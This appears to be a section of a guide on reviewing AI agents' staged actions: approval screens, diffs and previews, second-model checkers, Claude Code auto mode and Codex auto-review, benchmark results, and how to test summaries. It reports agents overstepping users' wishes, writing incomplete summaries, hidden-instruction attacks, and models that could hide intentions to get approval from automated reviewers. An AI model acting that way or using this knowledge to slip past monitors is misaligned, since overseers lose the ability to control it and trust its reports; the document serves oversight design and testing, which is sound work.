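A cautious approval screen would show all the consequential fields first and add the marks after a few seconds or when the reviewer moves to approve. It should also avoid making unmarked fields look safe. A green check mark beside the attachment would be misleading if the code had only checked the file for viruses, so a label such as "Contents not checked" would be more useful.

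### Diffs and previews

When an action changes something that already exists, the reviewer needs to see what was there before. A diff makes one changed line easy to find in a file of 1,000 lines. It also helps outside code: "Update the supplier's details" is much clearer when the screen shows that the phone number is the same and the bank account is different.

Diffs are less helpful when the change is large. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), changes written by models are typically larger and affect more files than those written by people, and they don't show reviewers where the risk lies. Generated files make this worse, because adding one software package can rewrite thousands of lines in a file that lists the exact version of every package the project uses. If 12 handwritten lines arrive with 8,000 generated ones, the lines that need judgment are 0.15% of the diff.

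If the screen hides generated files, reviewers can miss a harmful change in one of them, such as a new download address for a familiar package. Fixed code can instead extract the few facts that matter, such as which packages are new and which now come from a different address. It can also put the riskiest files, such as those that control permissions or payments, at the top.

Reviewers presumably miss more as a change gets larger, but it is hard to say how quickly. The code review experiment used small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and wasn't designed to measure the effect of size.

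Even a short, complete diff doesn't always show an action's effect. For example, a one-line command to delete old customer records doesn't show how many it will remove. A preview, also called a dry run, shows what the action would do without making the change permanent. The software can count the matching records and display a few of them. Many databases can also make the change provisionally, report the result and then undo it.

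If new records match the rule between the preview and the real run, the command will delete records that the reviewer never saw. The software can prevent this by applying the approval only to the records in the preview. A preview may also miss effects outside the database, such as emails that another program sends to customers when their accounts are deleted. More generally, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Approval Laundering* that an exactly named command can start further steps that the approval doesn't mention.

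### What cryptocurrency wallets show about readable fields

Signing requests in cryptocurrency wallets have become somewhat easier to read. An early method let websites request a signature on any data, which could appear as a meaningless string of characters. A newer standard, EIP-712, gives the data named fields, so a wallet can identify what each value is for. But according to Qin and Duan, wallets usually display those fields as raw technical text.

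The tool they built adds a one-sentence explanation based on templates, highlights important values and labels the request green, yellow or red. In their experiment, each person decided whether to sign six requests, with or without the tool.

| Request | Risk | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
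| Vote on a group decision | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap or move tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

People with the tool signed more of the safe requests and fewer of the dangerous ones. This is better than the result of the four-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, where the screens that helped people catch more bad actions also led them to reject more good ones. Qin and Duan report that correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2% overall, but they don't explain how they scored the medium-risk requests.

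Both dangerous requests used EIP-712, a signing format with named fields. About a third of the people with the ordinary screen signed them anyway, so named fields weren't enough by themselves.

The researchers report 64 people in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and the statistical tests also match a total of 103. With groups that small, the fall in signatures for the phishing request could be due to chance, but the fall for unlimited spending is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

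A bigger problem is that the experiment tested the explanation, highlighting and colors together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Participants mentioned the risk labels more than anything else. Some may have understood the requests better, while others may have just refused anything red. Participants who relied on the colors could approve a dangerous request if the tool labeled it green, which the experiment didn't test. One participant said a mistake by the tool would be "worse than no explanation", and the results with misplaced boxes on breast X-rays suggest this could be true.

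## Can a second model write or check the summary?

A second model can correct some of the errors in an agent's own summary, because it doesn't share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. It can write the summary itself, compare the agent's summary with the action, find evidence for the reviewer, or decide in the reviewer's place. Its performance depends heavily on what it reads. In one test where the danger was hidden inside a script, models that read only the text either let most of the harm through or blocked most of the safe commands too. When a model also received a record of what the command did, it prevented most of the harm and blocked almost no safe commands.

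### A summary written from the action alone

Suppose a second model receives Dana's email, the size of the mailing list and the contents of the workbook, but nothing the agent wrote about them. It might write "Sends a workbook with three sheets, including salaries, to Dana and a list of 340 people." The agent called the attachment the Q3 summary because it meant to send that. The second model never had that intention, so it has no reason to repeat the error. It also wouldn't describe tests the agent planned but never wrote, or pass on the agent's arguments for the action.

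But the action alone wouldn't show why the agent is trying to send the email, or whether the user meant to share the whole workbook. As with report.csv, the second model couldn't mention a restriction that wasn't in its input. An obvious compromise is to give it the user's messages along with the action, but not the agent's messages.

Anthropic compared these options when it built auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching real cases where the agent overstepped. Anthropic chose to give the classifier the user's messages and the tool calls. The same inputs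 would probably suit a model that writes summaries, though this classifier doesn't write them.

Even with the right messages, a model may have to guess what an action will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A separate file that the command doesn't mention determines what gets deleted. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then varied what the approving model received.

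| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The Caper system runs the command in an isolated environment with no network access to observe its effects. It records changes to files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files such as stored passwords. If the approving model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In one case, the user had asked for a routine database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper recorded the resulting drop in the database's size, from 32 KB to 20 KB.

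Predicting a command's effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, but the approving model couldn't use a prediction to rule out danger, so it blocked most of the safe commands. A summary writer that reads only a command's text would have the same problem, and might fill its summaries with warnings that reviewers learn to ignore.

The last two rows suggest that adding the conversation to the observed effects can do harm, since the number of harmful outcomes rose from one to eight. The numbers are small, and the damage in these tasks was usually clear from the effects. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that extra text can make an automated reviewer too lenient.

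Caper's method suits commands that change local files. Software can't send an email or make a payment just to see what happens, although it can look up the members of a mailing list. An attacker could also write a tool that does no harm until after the test.

### Why two models can share a blind spot

A second summary is most useful if its gaps are different from the first one's. Suppose the agent's summary and an independent one each leave out 20% of consequential details. If their omissions are unrelated, only 4% of the details will be missing from both. If they always leave out the same details, the second summary adds nothing. For two models with the same omission rate *q* and a correlation *ρ* between their omissions,

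share missing from both = *q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, the share is 12%. The second summary would help, but much less than it would if the share were 4%.

Two models may leave out similar things because they were trained on similar text or because both read the same hidden instructions. They may also have received the same incomplete information, which changing models won't fix. Wu and colleagues tested five existing approval systems that judge text, built on several different models, on a separate set of 682 tasks. With these systems, between 14.8% and 18.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval and 6.7% with Caper.

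### Checking the agent's summary against the action

The second model can look for mismatches between the agent's summary and the artifact instead of writing a new summary. In claim-by-claim checking, it splits the summary into separate statements and looks for support for each one. An accurate but incomplete summary, such as "Email Dana the Q3 summary", would pass.

To find omissions, the checker has to start with what the reviewer needs to know. It can answer a fixed list of questions from the summary alone, answer them again from the artifact, and flag every difference.

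| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | Dana | Dana and a list of 340 people |
| How much does it share? | The Q3 summary | Three sheets, one of them with salaries |
| Can the sender undo it? | Not stated | No |

Fixed code can supply many of the answers in the last column, so the model only has to check whether the summary matches them. The screen should then show the artifact's answer, because a warning such as "This summary may be incomplete" gives the reviewer little to act on. This method's weakness is that someone has to choose the questions in advance. For report.csv, the useful question is whether the file breaks a restriction the user set.

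Measured results for checkers are modest. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, checking a list of facts one by one still missed most of the notes with omissions. Gong and colleagues tried simple text similarity on pull requests, and it also did poorly because most of the descriptions it flagged weren't clearly wrong.

### Can a model find the decisions worth checking?

In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, a test of whether models can identify the decisions a user should verify and locate the evidence. It has three sets of 100 software tasks:

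- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from a project's documentation. The model has to notice behavior in the code that the documentation no longer specifies.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the documentation alone and changes five behaviors in the code, in ways the existing tests don't detect. The model has to find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions and cuts each one off just before the user objected to something. The model has to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

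SilentSwap is close to checking a summary, with the documentation in place of the summary and the altered code as the artifact.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models with the original material and again with an evidence graph. Fixed code builds the graph by splitting the material into small pieces, grouping the pieces that belong to one behavior, and linking related groups. In a coding session, for example, one group might contain a user's demand, the agent's action and its response. Every piece keeps a reference to its source, so a reader can go back to the original.

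The table shows the average score across the eight models and the highest score any of them reached with the graph. A perfect score is 1.

| Test set | What the score measures | Average without the graph | Average with the graph | Highest with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SpecGAP | Asking the user a good question about those it identified | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
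| SpecGAP | Locating the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap | Identifying the code responsible | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap with the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision to verify | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Quality of the supporting evidence | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
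| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Fixed rules produced the last score for each test set, and two language models assigned the others. The scores for identifying requirements and locating code in SpecGAP are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses something or reports something wrong. The final row gives the average share of sessions in which the models cited a correct piece of evidence, which was 51% without the graph and 56% with it.

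The graph helped models find evidence more than it helped them understand the changes. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap with the changed lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for understanding the changes stayed at 0.60. The choice of model affected understanding more than the graph did. Without the graph, understanding scores ranged from 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 0.69 for Kimi K3.

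For three of the models, the share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third to 53%. This drop in long sessions matters for staged actions because the reason to reject one may lie many steps back.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review process for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because the software reused a saved response. Codex didn't mention this on its own, but with the review it disclosed that it hadn't tested the live connection. Five selected cases can't show how often the review would work. Models read the evidence in the benchmark, so it's also unknown whether the graph would help people make better decisions.

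### Taking the reviewer to the evidence

A tool can also shorten the reviewer's search for evidence and leave the judgment to the reviewer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied 96 runs in which agents used websites to complete a task. On average, an agent took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages mattered for checking its answer.

Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out those pages and highlight the relevant parts. It reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position in place. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. If the agent searched the wrong location, the user can see and correct the mistake on the page.

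The researchers compared HANSEL's choices with pages that two people had marked by hand. About 80% of the pages HANSEL chose were relevant, and it found about 86% of all the relevant pages. A reviewer who looked only at HANSEL's selection would therefore miss about one relevant page in seven.

In a controlled study with 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced the time and perceived effort of tasks that participants completed correctly. Less effort is valuable if it leads more people to check. But because the comparison covers only correct results, it can't show whether people catch more of an agent's mistakes. In the study of Magentic-UI, a new interface also saved some time but didn't increase the share of mistakes people caught.

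HANSEL checks answers after an agent has finished, but the same idea would apply to staged actions. A payment screen could open the invoice at the line with the total, and the screen for Dana's email could open the workbook at the salary sheet.

### What automated reviewers read

Many requests never reach a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Codex's auto-review agent handles requests to act outside the area where Codex may work freely.

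| Information | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Included | Included |
| The agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| The exact action | Included | Included |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
| The agent's description or justification of the action | Withheld | Included, as of March 2026 |

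Anthropic withholds the agent's text from the classifier because that text could lead to a bad decision, for instance if it included a claim that the user had already implicitly approved something. Anthropic also withholds tool results because attackers often plant instructions in files and web pages. Without this information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Since the launch, Anthropic has had the software supply some facts directly to the classifier, such as whether a code repository is public.

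OpenAI gives the reviewer the agent's justification for an action. In a March 2026 code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, its developers kept the justification as a labeled field in the description of the action but stopped repeating it elsewhere in the reviewer's input. The reviewer's instructions at the time were to treat the whole request as untrusted evidence. Including the justification lets the reviewer see the action's purpose, but a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action.

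OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

In Dana's case, auto mode's classifier would receive the user's request and the tool call, so it could detect the mailing list. Its input probably wouldn't include the salary sheet, because the workbook's contents would appear only in a tool result. The input to Codex's reviewer might include the sheet if the agent had opened the workbook earlier. The reviewer could also inspect the file itself, but OpenAI says such checks are rare.

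### How much do automated reviewers catch?

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), but these commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test, a previous version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

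In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't approved overwriting the project's shared history.

The same version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would catch about eight of them and block about 40 safe ones. These false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

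OpenAI's figures are similar. In April 2026, auto-review rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. It also rejected 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions in three categories. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as deleting data, but many of the attacks auto-review allowed in those other categories weren't serious. With auto-review, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

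Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no approval step, so the test shows more about the models than about the classifier. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about automated review, because auto-review reduced successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

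Few tests have been run without Anthropic's involvement. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with requests whose target or scope was ambiguous, where Anthropic says the classifier tends to fail. Wu and colleagues included auto mode in their comparison, but ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model. Of their 102 tasks with hidden dangers, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode. When they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept the same models, 6.9% did. Anthropic's model might have done better, but the text of those requests and commands would not have revealed the danger.

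### Supervising irreversible actions

Most of these tests involve code, but *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested automated supervisors on refunds, cancellations, emails and stock adjustments at a simulated online store. Each of five models followed 87 recorded runs by other agents. Of these runs, 62 had ended in failure, but the supervisor didn't know which. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action with a better one, but it could step in only once per run.

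To score a replacement, the simulator restored the moment before the action and let the original agent continue from there five times. It did the same with the agent's original action:

score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action − 5 points for interrupting

Subtracting the original action's success rate matters because an agent sometimes recovers by luck on a second try.

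How well a model explained a failure was a poor guide to how well it could prevent one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding the decisive mistake when it knew that a run had failed, but it was the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points below its after-the-fact score on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best supervisors. Live supervision is harder in one respect, because the supervisor has to pick the right moment from an average of 17 per run. Five supervisors are too few to show how general the pattern is, but a company should test an automated reviewer on live decisions before relying on it.

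### Can one model vouch for another?

The argument against relying on a second model is that if a summary can't be trusted because a model wrote it, another model's approval can't be trusted either, and neither can a third's. The models may share blind spots, and an attacker who fools one may fool the other. Trębacz and colleagues accept part of this argument. They report that their testers sometimes misled auto-review into approving commands, and they say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

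The reply is that an automated reviewer only has to be better than a human one. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who says that for the main threats "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

The reply is convincing for plainly dangerous commands, which tired people approve and classifiers usually block. It is much weaker when the problem is missing from the reviewing model's input, as with the hidden scripts or the salary sheet. In those cases, a record of the command's effects or a list of the workbook's sheets would help more than another opinion on the same text.

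A separate judge may still help even when it sees the same evidence as the agent. Wu and colleagues tested another system, YoloFS, which shows an agent what its own commands changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. On the tasks with hidden dangers, 35.3% of YoloFS runs ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when Caper gave similar evidence to an independent model. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Caper's model decides before the changes become permanent.

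Having a person check the commands that auto mode's classifier allowed would have helped little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, so they did worst where a second check mattered most. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who knows the system and has only a few such changes to review may do much better than the testers did, especially if the screen shows what each change will affect.

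## How can a team test whether its summaries are good enough?

A team can test its summaries in two ways. The first is to compare summaries with the artifacts they describe and count false statements and omissions. The second is to give people approval requests, including some they should reject, and count their wrong decisions. The first test takes less effort, so it makes sense to run it first and fix the errors it finds. It can't replace the second, because reviewers sometimes approve an action even when the summary states the problem.

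### Part one: collecting actions the agent got wrong

A random sample of staged actions is a poor test because most staged actions are fine. If 2% are bad, a sample of 300 contains about six bad actions. Even if all six summaries stated the reason to reject the action, the team would learn very little about the mention rate, which is the share of all bad actions whose summaries do this. Finding 300 bad actions this way would mean reading about 15,000 staged actions.

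A team can find mistakes more quickly by checking requests that users rejected, actions that someone later reversed, and incident reports. It can find more by running test tasks where mistakes are likely, such as working in a folder with two similarly named files.

Each test case should pair a mistake the agent made itself with the summary it wrote at the time. If a tester instead adds a mailing list to a good email by hand and asks a model to describe the result, the summary may well mention the list, because the model didn't add it through a misunderstanding that would also affect the summary.

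Logs also contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, possibly because the summary mentioned them. To find the others, someone has to read a random sample of approved actions in full. The test set should include good actions too, so that raters can't assume every case contains a problem.

### Listing the details before reading the summary

For each case, the team saves the artifact, the user's request and the summary as they stood when the agent asked for approval. It then works through five steps:

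1. Two people who know the work read the artifact and the request, but not the summary. Each decides whether to approve and lists every fact that would change the decision.
2. They compare their lists, and a senior colleague settles any differences.
3. They read the summary and mark each listed fact as stated, vague or missing.
4. They check every statement in the summary against the artifact.
5. They grade each false statement and omission by the harm it could cause.

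The order matters because someone who has already read "Email Dana the Q3 summary" may check the recipient and the file name and stop there.

A published medical study is a model for most of this. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) to check 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

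The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.5%) contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%). They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were the bigger problem overall, because 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations.

The percentages also depend on what the researchers count. Many sentences in a consultation don't belong in a note, so an omission rate based on all of them looks low. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* scored five AI scribes on key clinical elements, and on average 26.3% of those were missing or wrong. The tools also differed, so the choice of what to count doesn't explain the whole gap. For approvals, the omission rate should be a share of consequential details or of bad actions, not of everything in the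 artifact.

### Grading omissions by severity

Few studies of medical summaries analyze the risk to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one did.

Asgari and colleagues graded harm by how serious it was, whether the patient would recover, and how many patients it affected. Anthropic used a similar scale from 0 to 10 for the actions of coding agents. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A simpler scale for approvals could have four grades:

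| Grade | What the omission could lead to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An error that takes a minute to fix | An invitation gives the wrong room |
| Moderate | Extra work or embarrassment | A client receives an unfinished draft |
| Major | A loss that is costly to reverse | An order is for 500 units, not 50 |
| Critical | Serious harm that nobody can reverse, or harm to many people | 340 people receive the salary sheet |

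Raters should consider the facts missing from a summary together. Sending the Q3 figures to 340 colleagues might be harmless, and so might sending the salary sheet to Dana if she runs payroll, but sending the salary sheet to 340 colleagues is critical.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, turned severity into a score. They tested seven commercial scribes on eight consultations performed by actors. Four doctors rated every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the average of their ratings became the error's weight, *w*. One version of the score was

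impact = e^*w* − e,

where e is about 2.718. An error with a weight of 2 scores 4.67 and one with a weight of 5 scores 146, so a fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors. Only 5.3% of them had a weight of 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, but they still accounted for 60% of the errors that severe. Longer summaries didn't have significantly fewer severe errors.

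A score like this is useful for comparing two versions of a summary writer. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release a version, because a version could make up for a critical omission by avoiding 31 trivial ones. The team should count critical omissions separately and discuss any error on which raters differ widely. For example, three ratings of 2 and one of 5 average 2.75, which gives an impact of only 12.9 even though the doctor who gave the 5 thought the error could be fatal.

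### Do the raters agree?

In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, three raters looked for errors in notes that a model had rewritten. Their agreement score was 0.64, below the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67. The two people who labeled pull requests for Gong and colleagues did much better, with a score of 0.892 on a related measure called kappa:

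κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement matters when errors are rare. Suppose two raters each find omissions in 5% of summaries and agree on 95% of cases. If they had each marked 5% of summaries at random, they would have agreed on 90.5%, so κ is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. With a score that low, the team probably needs a clearer definition of a consequential detail before it rates more cases.

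Using a model as the rater would save time. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, clinicians designed the scoring rubric and a model scored each field for omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions. A rubric helps because the model doesn't have to work out what the summary should include. But the model that wrote a summary shouldn't grade it, since it may misread the artifact the same way twice. Other models also miss many omissions, so people should score the summaries of all the bad actions.

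### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the summaries of 300 bad actions all state the reason to reject. The true omission rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For any number of cases *n*,

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Bad actions tested, with no omissions | Omission rate could still be as high as |
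|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One of the best versions that Asgari and colleagues tested had no major omissions in 25 notes. By this formula, up to 11% of its notes could still have one. The true rate could be even higher, because the researchers refined the instructions over several rounds on the same consultations.

If the test finds omissions, the team can report the mention rate with a confidence interval. For example, if 48 of 60 summaries state the problem, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%. All of these figures assume independent cases, so 300 variations on one attachment mistake would be much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated cases.

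A model may also write a different summary each time it summarizes the same action. Yan had a model classify 20 tools by what they could do, ten times each. The action labels changed between runs for five of the ten difficult tools, but for none of the ten clear ones. A team should therefore generate several summaries for each of the harder cases.

### Part two: planting bad actions among good ones

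In part two, people approve or reject staged actions from part one, and nothing they approve takes effect. Each person uses one of three screens, which show the summary alone, the exact fields alone, or both. If people catch fewer bad actions with both than with the fields alone, they are probably skipping the fields because of the summary. The team should then remove the summary or hide it behind a button.

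Participants shouldn't know that the study is about catching bad actions, or they will look for them. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues kept this from their participants, as did Anthropic. Participants should have a real task to finish, so that approvals interrupt them as they would at work. They should also consent to taking part without knowing the study's full purpose, and the team should explain it to them afterwards.

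The team should pair each bad action with a harmless version, such as the same email without the salary sheet. Otherwise, it can't tell whether reviewers are spotting the problem or refusing every action of that kind.

The team should also vary the bad actions it tests. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action approved 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of the public posts saying that the user was traveling. A study with only one of these actions would mainly have measured how people feel about that action.

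Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, so the instructions should include a restriction, such as "don't share pay data", that each bad action clearly violates.

Bad actions should be rare, and their positions random. Some should appear within the first ten requests and others after fifty, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer late in a session. For each screen, the team should record four results:

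- wrongful approvals, as a share of bad actions
- wrongful refusals, as a share of good actions
- the time each decision takes
- people's confidence, which the team can ask about after a random selection of decisions as well as the planted ones

People may behave differently in a study than at work. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), from the computer security research group LERSSE, describes an experiment on browser warnings in which people's actions differed strongly from what they said they would do on their own computers. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* notes that people are more likely to take risks in a lab than in daily life. The differences a lab study finds between screens are therefore probably more reliable than the rates it measures. A team that needs the actual rates can plant occasional harmless trials in its own product.

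### How many decisions does part two need?

Suppose people wrongly approve 40% of bad actions with one screen, and the team wants to detect a fall to 30% with another. The number of independent decisions needed for each screen is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 is for 95% confidence. The 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom line is the square of the difference the team wants to detect. With rates of 0.4 and 0.3,

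*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

Halving the difference would require about four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless every time. If each person decides on *k* bad actions and the correlation between those decisions is *ρ*, the team has to multiply *n* by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 12 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, which raises the requirement to about 741 decisions per screen, or 62 people per screen and 186 for all three. If the correlation were 1, the multiplier would be 12, because each person's 12 decisions would provide no more information than one. The 0.1 is an assumption that the team should check in a pilot, because at 0.3 each screen would need 127 people.

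The 12 decisions also have to be about bad actions, since only those can be wrongly approved. If only 2% of requests are bad, each person would need to review 600 requests to see 12 bad ones, which is realistic only over weeks of ordinary work. For a single session, it may be better to plant one bad action per person and recruit about 353 people per screen. Detecting a drop in the catch rate as large as Anthropic's, from 17% early in a session to 5% late, would take about 103 people at each position.

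By this standard, the four-screen study by Hossain and colleagues was small. With a correlation of 0.1, the 120 decisions on bad requests for each screen provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. That is enough to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 20%, but not one from 40% to 30%.

Showing that a screen doesn't cause more wrongful refusals also takes a large sample. Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that their best screen lowered approvals of good requests by more than five percentage points compared with the log. If people approve 90% of good actions with both screens, ruling out a five-point drop with 80% power takes about 565 independent decisions on good actions per screen.

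### Different thresholds for an invitation and a transfer

The acceptable rate of wrongful approvals depends on how common bad actions are and how much they cost. If *b* is the share of actions that are bad, *L* the loss from approving one, and *A* the average loss per action that the team will accept, then

highest acceptable rate of wrongful approvals = *A* / (*b* × *L*).

The figures in the table are invented.

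| | Calendar invitation | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are bad (*b*) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Loss from approving a bad one (*L*) | €5 | €50,000 |
| Acceptable average loss per action (*A*) | €0.05 | €0.50 |
| Highest acceptable rate of wrongful approvals | 50% | 1% |

A summary alone could be good enough for the invitation. If people wrongly approve 26 of 65 bad invitations (40%), the 95% upper limit is about 50%, so the screen just passes. Wrongful refusals may matter more for invitations. If 20 of 1,000 invitations are bad, refusing 10% of the good ones would waste 98 people's time, while approving half of the bad ones would let through only 10. The team might therefore limit wrongful refusals to 5% for invitations but accept 10% for transfers, where a second look is a minor burden compared with the possible loss.

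To pass, the transfer screen would need about 300 independent decisions on bad transfers without one wrongful approval. No screen studied so far comes close to that. People using the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested approved 24% of bad requests. Even if two people with that error rate independently reviewed every transfer, about 6% of the bad ones would get through. A team shouldn't rely on any screen alone for such payments. Fixed code should also compare the account with the supplier's records and stop the transfer if they differ.

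An invitation with a confidential file attached, or one that goes to 3,000 people outside the company, needs the stricter threshold too.

### Testing again after a change

A change that sounds like an improvement can make summaries worse. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract the facts from each transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier version without this step. The team should repeat part one after any change to the model, its instructions or the agent's tools. Changing one thing at a time, as Asgari and colleagues aimed to do, makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

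The team also needs to test the summaries on cases it hasn't used to improve them. Yan refined a model's instructions on 20 labeled tools, then froze the instructions and tested the model on another 100. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, so some of the bad actions in the test should come from that version. Otherwise, the team could be testing how well the summaries disclose errors that the agent no longer makes.

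The team doesn't need to run part two after every model update, because it takes more work and reviewers don't change with each update. The team can run it when the screen changes, when the mention rate drops, and occasionally to check whether experienced reviewers are still reading.
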